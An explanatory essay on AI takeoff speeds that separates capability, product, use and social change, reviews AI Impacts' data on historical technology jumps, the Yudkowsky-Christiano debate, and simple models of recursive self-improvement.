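# Sudden or gradual AI progress, and what an assistant that solves personal problems would mean for the pace of social change

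## The question and a thought experiment

Artificial intelligence (AI) may improve a little each year or in a sudden leap. Researchers often use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect that period to last months, others expect years or decades, and some doubt that it will happen at all. A second question is how fast either kind of progress would change the way people work, look after their health, settle quarrels and find company. Someone can expect a leap in ability but slow change in daily life, or expect gradual gains in ability to upend daily life within a year.

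A thought experiment helps separate the two questions. Suppose that one morning everyone wakes up with a new program on their phone. Anyone can describe a personal problem to it in ordinary words, and it fixes the problem at once. The program is free and works in every language. What has changed by that evening, after a year, and after ten years?

Following one imagined user, Ruth, through the day gives reason to doubt that everything would be different by the evening. Ruth moved out of a flat in the spring, and her old landlord has kept her $1,200 deposit because of a carpet stain that she says was there when she arrived. She gets a headache two or three afternoons a week. She is also lonely, because she came to the city for a job and knows nobody outside work.

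The deposit is a harder problem than it looks. The assistant takes about a minute to read the lease, look through the photographs, find the rule that applies and write the letter. But the landlord has the money, and he has the assistant too. That same morning, he told it his problem was a tenant who ruined a carpet. No device can give both him and Ruth what they asked for. They might settle by lunchtime at $700. If he refuses, Ruth's claim joins the queue at a court where half the city's former tenants have also filed that day, so by evening the court may well be slower than it was the day before.

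After a year, landlords may have stopped keeping deposits on weak grounds because they expect every tenant to contest. After ten years, insurance or higher rent may have replaced deposits altogether. That would be a bigger change than Ruth's refund, and it would come from landlords responding to tenants in general, whatever happened in her case.

Nobody is trying to stop Ruth from getting rid of her headache. If it comes from skipping lunch, good questions may find the cause in ten minutes, and she will feel better soon after she eats. If only a scan would show the cause, the assistant can book one, but it cannot add a scanner to the hospital. If nobody yet knows what causes headaches like hers, somebody has to find out first, which probably means studying people who have headaches and waiting for the results.

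Loneliness is the hardest of the three to score. The assistant can keep Ruth company from the first minute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, already defines an "AI companion" in its glossary as a system that simulates a personal relationship with its user. If Ruth feels less alone, some people would say the problem is fixed, and others would say the assistant had only dulled it. If she wants friends, other people have to meet her more than once and like her. But thousands of people in her city may have told the assistant the same thing that morning. It could introduce forty of them to each other by the weekend, or it could be such good company that none of them goes to meet the others.

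So by the evening Ruth may have some money, a theory about her headaches and an entry in her calendar. Nobody could tell how much that changes her life, let alone life in the city, just from knowing how clever the assistant is.

### A strong version and a limited one

Part of the trouble is that the word "fixed" leaves open how a problem gets fixed. In the strong version of the thought experiment, the assistant immediately resolves any problem the user describes, by whatever means necessary. When Ruth mentions the headache, it stops. In the limited version, the assistant can only advise and act through a computer. It can search, write, book, pay and file. It cannot do physical tasks, and it has no more authority over a landlord or a hospital than Ruth has.

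The strong version is close to circular, because stipulating that every personal problem vanishes guarantees that the evening looks different. It is still useful as an upper bound, because any obstacle that remains in it will remain however much AI improves. The quarrel over the carpet is one such obstacle, since two people want the same $1,200. The limited version is the one that somebody might build, and firms already sell early agents that do parts of it.

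Two terms from the field describe what such an assistant would consist of. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as drafting, translating or summarising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, for instance by taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. After a language model writes Ruth's letter, an agent can send it, watch for the reply and file the claim if no reply comes.

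Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists several competing definitions. Under one, AGI can do most economically valuable work. Under another, it matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A related term, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

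The choice matters here because a forecast of transformative AI is already a forecast about society, so it can't also be evidence of how quickly society would change after AI became more capable. AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people at cognitive tasks, raises a different difficulty. It would give Ruth something like a free lawyer, a free doctor and a patient friend, available at any hour. Most people have never had that much help, but even someone with a good lawyer has to wait for the court.

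### Four stages of progress

"Progress in AI" can refer to at least four things, and Ruth's morning runs them together:

- **Capability:** a system somewhere can do the task when someone tests it.
- **Product:** a company offers that capability in a form that people can get and operate.
- **Use:** people bring their problems to it, and go on doing so.
- **Society:** courts, clinics, employers, landlords and habits rearrange themselves around it.

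The division follows one in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread like electricity or the internet. They call developing new methods "invention" and developing products "innovation". "Adoption" is one person's or one firm's decision to use the technology, and "diffusion" is the wider process by which adoption rises, which may require changes to organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides of the same title give a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, measure methods. Studies of how much a tool helps the people who have it measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the adaptation that follows. AI can score high on one of these measures without scoring high on the next.

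Sarma and colleagues use only three stages: the capability exists, widely used products or workflows incorporate it, and measurable effects on society begin. That may be enough for forecasting, but it misses a distinction that matters for Ruth, between having the assistant on her phone and telling it that she is lonely. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability almost instantly, but that doesn't determine how many of them use it, for how long or for what.

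Any stage can be sudden while the others are gradual. "Sudden" here means too fast for people to adjust while the change is happening. Stricter measures compare a jump with the trend before it. The cases in the table are invented.

| How the assistant arrives | Capability | Product | Use | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything happens overnight, as in the thought experiment | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden |
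| A developer makes a leap in the laboratory and releases it piece by piece over years | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual |
| AI improves steadily, one free launch puts it on every phone, and most people take years to form the habit | Gradual | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual |
| The product gets a little better each month until it is worth the bother, and then nearly everyone takes it up | Gradual | Gradual | Sudden | Gradual |
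| More tenants contest their deposits each year until landlords, all in one season, stop asking for deposits | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual | Sudden |

The literature also includes mixed cases like these. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, although the rate of improvement is the same. A January 2026 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center considers a case in which the first stage, work on better models, stops. It predicts that the last stage would continue, with existing AI changing the world for years as smartphones and the internet did.

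The stages do affect one another. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint Asterisk article with forecasters who expect much faster change, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers could not build a strong form of AGI in a laboratory alone, because they would need a feedback loop with the real world. On that view, slow use holds back capability. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself and so shorten the later stages. The table shows only that knowing the speed of one stage is not enough to predict the speed of the others.

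Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The two seem to disagree, but both could be right. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who do not worry much about extinction from AI expect AGI very soon and a transformed world a very long time after it. She notes that takeoff speed is classically defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but she thinks both terms are slippery. She would rather measure takeoff by outcomes in the world, such as how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring.

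### The argument for overnight change

Now that we have separated the stages, we can list what someone must believe to conclude that the assistant would transform society overnight. Four premises seem necessary.

1. The ability to solve people's problems arrives suddenly.
2. Nearly everyone gets the assistant and uses it at once.
3. People's problems are of a kind that it can fix quickly.
4. Individual fixes add up to social change at the same speed.

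This argument is a reconstruction, since the reasoning usually stays implicit and a single sentence may suggest most of it. For example, a reader in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread quotes the sentence "Suddenly, everyone will have access to a super-smart personal assistant". "Suddenly" is premise 1. "Everyone will have access" is half of premise 2, and the other half, that everyone uses the assistant, is left unstated. Premises 3 and 4 do not appear, but a reader who feels that such a sentence describes a new world has probably assumed them without noticing.

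Writers on takeoff have argued most directly about Premise 1. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace describes the idea as a big jump from a world much like the present one to a world with fairly impressive AI doing things for which nobody had prepared. She distinguishes this from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and each step makes the next one easier. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that such a feedback loop could go fast without strictly being a discontinuity, and the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish jumps from fast but continuous progress. Ruth would have trouble telling them apart. The overnight argument requires the assistant to become useful suddenly to someone like her, and the invented IQ that triples every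 year suggests that this might happen without any jump in the underlying trend.

Premise 2 covers two stages, the product and its use. Premise 3 concerns the problems more than the AI, and Ruth's three problems already point to different conclusions about it. Premise 4 assumes that if the assistant improves a hundred million lives by the evening, society has improved by the evening too. This assumption is easy to overlook because it looks like addition, but Ruth's deposit shows how individual gains can fail to add up. One tenant with a perfect advocate gets her money back, but if every tenant and every landlord has one, the court might jam or deposits might disappear altogether, and we can't tell which from Ruth's case alone.

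The argument needs all of its premises, because one slow step can delay the whole change. Suppose that the ability appears in a day, that the product reaches everyone within a month, and that courts and clinics need ten years to reorganise. Society would then take about ten years to rearrange, and cutting the first step from a day to an hour would make almost no difference. Economists and engineers call the slow step a bottleneck. This is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor say, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. Someone who expects overnight change has to show that every step is fast, or that the other steps can get around any slow one.

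Even if the chain breaks, change could still be fast, because AI might transform society without solving personal problems first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. It too uses a thought experiment, a historical one, to show how disruptive that would be. If the paper is right, Ruth's world could change around her before her claim is heard.

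## How a sudden jump is defined and measured

The overnight argument assumes that the ability to solve people's problems arrives suddenly. To compare this assumption with history, we need a measure of suddenness that works for bridges and telegraphs as well as for AI. The research group AI Impacts calls a single advance a "discontinuity" if it pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of the jump by the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement.

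For a trend that rises by a steady amount, the formula is:

size of jump in years = (actual value − value expected on trend) ÷ yearly gain on trend

Suppose a program's test score has been rising by 5 points a year, and the trend predicts a score of 60 this year. A new version scores 80. That is 20 points above the trend, so the jump is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 years of progress at the earlier rate.

If a quantity grows by a constant factor, we measure a jump by counting doublings. Suppose the quantity doubles every year and reaches 8 times its expected value. Since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, it is three doublings ahead, so the jump is 3 years.

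The size of a jump is given in years of progress at the old pace, so the amount of improvement depends on what that pace was. A ten-year jump is an improvement of about 10% on a trend that grows by 1% a year, but about a thousandfold on a trend that doubles every year.

The size of a jump also depends on which trend we assume the past followed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow something else. The SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against an exponential trend, it was around 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Against that curve, the Great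 Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

The formula doesn't work for things that are entirely new. In an example from AI Impacts, the number of Xootr scooters in the world was zero until the first day of production. The yearly gain had also been zero, so by the formula the jump was infinitely large. The same is true of every new product, so the researchers exclude first appearances and look for jumps in measures that were already improving.

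Nothing like the assistant existed before the morning Ruth wakes up, so it has no past trend of its own to measure a jump against. AI Impacts argues that if a new thing is important, some broader measure with a history should jump as well. Tenants were getting deposits back long before the assistant existed, for example, so we can ask how far the share of deposits they recover rises above its trend.

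### Ten large jumps

To find out how common jumps are, the researchers behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused them:

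| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 19th century | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
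| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
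| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, which together brought in around ninety suggestions. Their high rate of twelve in 38 is therefore at best an upper limit on the rate for trends picked at random. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also warns that much of the data is somewhat unreliable, although she would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

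Even in this sample, large robust jumps happened only about once per thousand years of trend, but on average they accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

Famous advances do not always produce sudden jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast before doctors could have used it widely. The researchers also found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT, but the evidence on cost is weak and does not clearly show that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

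The kind of measure seems to matter more. AI Impacts distinguished features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a large jump, but none of the six trends in main-job performance did. A feature can jump without a similar improvement in how well the product does its job. The Great Eastern was a jump in ship size, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, but was only accurate enough to hit a city.

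Six trends are a small sample, but they give reason to doubt that a jump in some impressive feature means a jump in solved problems. For example, the assistant could suddenly draft letters much faster without becoming any better at its main job, which is to get Ruth her money.

Jumps may be more useful as warnings that more fast progress will follow. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

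### Fast progress without a jump

Progress can also speed up greatly without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more when it compared the records with one straight line, because the records came so close together that none was far from the long-run average. Splitting the history into several shorter trends produces four jumps, the largest of 25 years.

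*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, so it would probably classify the jet cars differently. It calls progress "fast but continuous" if a single steep or accelerating curve describes all of it. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits such a curve, even though the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a graph marked in millennia.

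Progress can be extremely fast and still follow a trend. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without ever departing from its trend. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

A report by Tom Davidson, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff speed by capability. Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this will take about three years. Such progress would be extraordinarily fast, but it could happen without a single jump.

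### World output as a test

Other definitions of takeoff speed are based on effects on the world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. These categories don't specify what has to happen during that time. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact test, in which a takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

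For output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of about 19% a year, because 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. At 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which Bostrom might well have called moderate, would thus include four years of growth at about six times the 3% rate, followed by much faster growth.

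Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the same test to estimates of world output since prehistory. He checked whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, and one of them coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The oldest figures are too sparse to support strong conclusions. Even the Industrial Revolution therefore counts as slow on this test.

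Christiano's test measures speed, and it can classify two equally smooth curves differently. A commenter on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the total almost doubled in those four years. A little growth in human output would make this a slow takeoff.

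If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total rose only from about 1 to 1.5, so this takeoff is fast, although neither version has a jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to transform the world abruptly, has a more basic objection. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he expects world output to stay on trend until the world suddenly ends. He thinks regulation and reluctance would keep earlier AI from being adopted widely enough to double the economy in four years. If he is right, normal growth figures would not be evidence that a takeoff is far away.

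### Years of technology in a calendar year

Cotra prefers to count how many years of progress in physical technology each calendar year brings. Her baseline is the human pace of progress over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how fast these fields would move if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

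She describes three kinds of answer. On the classic fast view, AI that does AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then, in months, weeks or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On what people call the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it depends on, so progress accelerates more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view there is no takeoff, and AI either makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from slowing down.

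Someone who holds the third view can expect AGI very soon but a transformed world much later, or never. They see automating research as one more innovation that keeps economic growth in rich countries at around 2% a year, or perhaps raises it by half a percentage point.

Cotra suspects that definitions account for some of the gap as well. She argues that people with the shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI, and the earlier someone places AGI, the longer the wait for radical superintelligence will look. Two people could therefore expect the same machines in the same years and still report very different takeoff speeds.

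Cotra and AI Impacts both count years of progress at the old pace, but AI Impacts applies this measure to a single advance and Cotra applies it to a sustained rate. Suppose batteries make ten years' worth of progress at the old pace in each calendar year, in twelve equal monthly steps. Each step is worth ten months, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, yet after a decade batteries would have made a century of progress.

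Physical technology is also only one of many outcomes. Ruth's city could have next century's batteries while the queue at its court remained as long as it is now.

### A flight that was sudden and gradual

Sudden progress has so many definitions that people who argue about it may only be arguing about words. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a good case for testing this.

The 1919 flight across the Atlantic was one of the clearest jumps on record when measured by crossing speed, but not when measured by aircraft speed. It took around 16 hours, at an average speed about four times that of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

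Grace explains how both can be true. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes kept getting faster while they still lacked the range to cross. When one could make the crossing, 16 years of gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record at once.

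People who call this a discontinuity may agree with those who call it steady progress about every speed, distance and date. If so, they disagree only about words, and they can settle it by saying which measure they mean.

But they might also have disagreed in 1910 about what would happen next, and that disagreement would have been about more than words. Someone who followed only ships would have expected the next record to be slightly better than the last, while someone who also followed the range and speed of planes could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, which had to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

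Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much AI will change the world before it becomes very powerful, however either of them defines a jump. Yudkowsky grants that one can always find some step in a process that looks continuous. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical. But he denies that the effects of such precursors must be proportionate, so AI with nearly all of the final ability need not have changed the world much. Christiano expects that such AI would already have changed it a good deal.

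The overnight argument depends on the share of problems like Ruth's that an assistant can see through to the end. Scores on every test of the underlying AI could rise steadily while that share jumps, much as the Atlantic record did in 1919. The share could also barely change after a sudden improvement in a feature that was never holding Ruth back.

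## Arguments that AI ability will jump, and the replies

Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one from AI needs a reason to think AI is different. The best-known reasons are that humans evolved from apes in a short time, that intelligence may depend on one simple discovery, and that a new kind of machine may be good from the start. AI Impacts reviewed these and several other arguments and found none convincing, though it left the question open because many people who have studied it disagree.

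### From apes to humans

The argument from evolution has four steps:

1. People can do things that no other ape can do, such as write laws and build reactors.
2. The evolutionary distance is short. Our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees some six or seven million years ago, and our brains are only about three times as large.
3. So a small change to a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves.
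4. AI research will cross the same stretch, and AI ability will leap when it does.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The last is doubtful, because evolution did not favour the abilities that AI developers want. It favoured apes that survived and did well among other apes, and it is unclear that early humans were so much better at that than their predecessors. Ability at physics could jump because evolution had never selected for it, just as a runner who takes up swimming may improve more at it in a week than in the ten years before. AI Impacts argues that if evolution had selected for physics, there could have been creatures with chimp-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse. AI developers work directly on the abilities they want, so they should come across the somewhat worse versions first.

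It is also unclear what changed between apes and humans. Someone who grew up alone in a forest, without language, would not build a reactor. Much of human success may come from groups' ability to keep and pass on what their members learn. If so, a language model starts with a good part of that advantage, because it has learned from a large share of what people have written. AI may already have made the leap from ape to human, or at least the part that came from culture.

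One version of the argument is that if a brain three times as large makes the difference between a chimp and a physicist, running AI on more hardware might also bring outsized gains. But adding hardware is one of the easiest things for developers to try, so it would be odd for them to leave those gains until the end. The gains would arrive suddenly only if some other change first made hardware far more useful.

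Nobody knows how much AI research a given stretch of evolution corresponds to, either. Seven million years is short compared with the nearly four billion years of life on Earth, but it might correspond to a month of AI research or to twenty years of it. The argument would be much stronger if individual humans, without their culture, turned out to be far better than apes at some mental task that evolution had long selected for.

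### Intelligence as one discovery

Some people expect a jump because they think intelligence is simple:

1. People find simple things in a few steps, perhaps in one.
2. If a simple thing is also very valuable, finding it is a huge advance.
3. Intelligence, or something close to it, is both simple and very valuable.
4. So whoever finds it will make a huge advance in a few steps, perhaps in one.

The argument depends on the third premise. Its supporters point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Some also think that a large class of intellectual work may require little more than the mental moves needed for the board game Go. Others suspect that the discovery has already been made, and that it is deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data.

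A single idea can greatly reduce the computation a task needs. Suppose a computer has to put a million names in order. The obvious method inserts each name into its place among the names already sorted, which needs about 250 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, is simple enough to explain to a child and needs only about 20 million, a more than ten-thousandfold reduction.

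Yet merge sort did not cause a jump of that size in practice, because people knew the fast method before the slow one could become standard on computers. By 1938 a machine could already merge two ordered stacks of punched cards, and the mathematician John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, at the start of electronic computing.

AI Impacts replies more generally that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. To expect a jump in AI ability, it argues, we would need evidence both that intelligence is simpler than most inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

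If deep learning is already the discovery, what remains is mostly more hardware and better ways of using it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that since 2019 better methods have cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 a year on average. That average could hide a few large steps, but no single missing discovery was holding everything back.

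### A new kind of machine that starts high

Another argument for a jump is that the first machine of a new kind may already be good at something important:

1. A new kind of machine has no earlier versions, so some measures go straight from zero to wherever the first one starts.
2. That starting point can be high, because a very poor version may not work at all. The Wright brothers' first plane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the width of a sparrow first.
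3. AGI would be an unusually new kind of machine.
4. So its first working version could start high on measures that matter to society.

AI Impacts thinks it is no accident that hardly anyone cares about the width of a plane, since an important new machine should also change some older, broader measure. A machine that could suddenly revolutionise the economy would also be suddenly better at turning resources into profit, which firms have long worked to improve. People are far from perfect, yet most manage, which is evidence against the idea that a general intelligence must be either superb or useless.

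A half-finished word processor, though, is useless. If AI research passes through a long stage like that, laboratory progress could be steady but yield nothing useful until a good product suddenly appeared. This is probably the best argument that useful AI will start at a high level of ability. It fits present-day AI badly, because developers have been selling flawed versions for years and people have found uses for them.

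A related argument is that copying could cause a jump. The first AGI might take years to build, but making a million copies would take little extra effort, so the amount of intelligence in the world might leap as soon as one system worked. However, all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can go on every computer in a day, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can magnify a jump that has some other cause, but AI Impacts does not see how it could start one. If Ruth's assistant reached a billion phones on the same morning, the size of the change would still depend on how much better it was than the assistant it replaced.

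### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

All of these replies assume that something nearly as good usually comes first. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this assumption at length in 2021.

Christiano argues that if an ability is valuable, people will already be paying for a slightly worse version, and firms will already be spending to improve it. He therefore expected almost all profits from AI to come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. He would have found it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion on an AI and then earn $100 billion a year from it. He guessed that machine translation was worth something like $100 million a year and that this figure would come closer to doubling each year than to rising tenfold.

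Yudkowsky thought trends might hold or break. He said somebody can always draw a straight line through the past afterwards, once they know which graph to draw. He would not have been especially surprised to see machine translation leap into new areas, but he was much less sure that anyone's profits would reflect it.

People who expected AI ability to jump pointed to horses and cars. Breeders had gradually made horses faster for generations. An investor in the 1880s could have reasonably expected that trend to continue, bet on horses, and lost everything when cars replaced them.

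Christiano replied that cars replaced horses slowly, and that many bad cars came before the good ones. A better method usually starts out worse than the old one and later overtakes it, and this happens all the time in trends that look smooth. But because the early cars were bad, they hardly affected the horse trade and attracted little money until they were nearly good enough. That left a lot of room for fast improvement once the money came.

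Both descriptions fit the car, but they differ in what an investor should watch and in how much money the crude version is likely to attract. Investors are already spending heavily on language models, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a vastly better version of them. An approach that hardly anyone is working on could still surprise them, as the car surprised people who knew only horses.

Christiano accepted that jumps happen, and guessed that about 10% of progress on the algorithms people care about, counted in multiples, comes from big jumps. AI Impacts found a similar figure, 14%, in its historical trends, although the two figures cover different things. Rare jumps could still cause a large share of the damage to people who were not expecting them.

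Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky said they would both extrapolate straight lines for the next few years, and Christiano complained that a view could never lose if it made the same predictions as its rival. The one question they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best secondary-school students have nine hours to solve six problems.

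Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano at first said less than 4%, then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and settled on about 8% for gold. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an AI that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

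Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Based on this question alone, someone who had trusted the two equally should have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much afterwards. If no AI had won, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84.

But the question tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics more than whether its ability would jump. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some of the problems. So a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's view implies, but it came sooner than he had expected. His other signal was money, which would have given little warning because few people were paying for Olympiad proofs in the meantime. In 2021 he had allowed for this, saying that gold could come well before any massive economic effect.

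### A loop that speeds up without a jump

AI could also advance rapidly without a jump, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. This feedback loop is the basis for the idea of an "intelligence explosion". AI Impacts objects that such feedback is common and very rarely grows fast enough, for long enough, to take over. For example, savings earn interest on their interest, but this has never let one saver take over the world economy.

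Two forces pull against each other in the loop. Better AI gets more research done, but every discovery leaves the harder ones for later. In a simple model, let A stand for AI ability, a for the return to research effort, and b for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, research becomes 2^a times as productive and the next ideas become 2^b times as hard to find. So:

research speed is proportional to A^(a − b)

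Research speed here means the number of doublings of A per year. If a is larger than b, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If b is larger, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
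| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

If the pattern in the first column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Nothing real does that, but the arithmetic explains why people talk about an explosion. Even so, the column contains no jump. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and by the end of the second doubling AI is less than two months ahead of the steady trend in the middle column.

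The columns are also hard to tell apart early on. One path reaches a thousandfold gain in about six years and the other in about twenty, but someone who measured only the second doubling would have to distinguish 10.4 months from 13.8 using uncertain test scores.

Cunningham and colleagues study richer versions of this model. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power. They test for this by measuring how much the rate of new improvements rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if that rise is more than 1% and fades if it is less. In the simple model the rise is (1 + a − b)%, which is 1.2% in the first column and 0.8% in the last. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1%, so steady progress there has needed more and more research.

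The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. An explosion is not certain, because even an AI that does all of its own research will slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than it gets better at finding them.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also put rough numbers into their model, measuring ability on an index that combines many AI tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on that index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of their own gains, they estimated that the true effect had been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

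That is three-fifths of what the model requires, so on this estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But they think the effect has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. The estimate rests on weak data. For example, they found no public figures on how much computing power companies use to run AI that does research.

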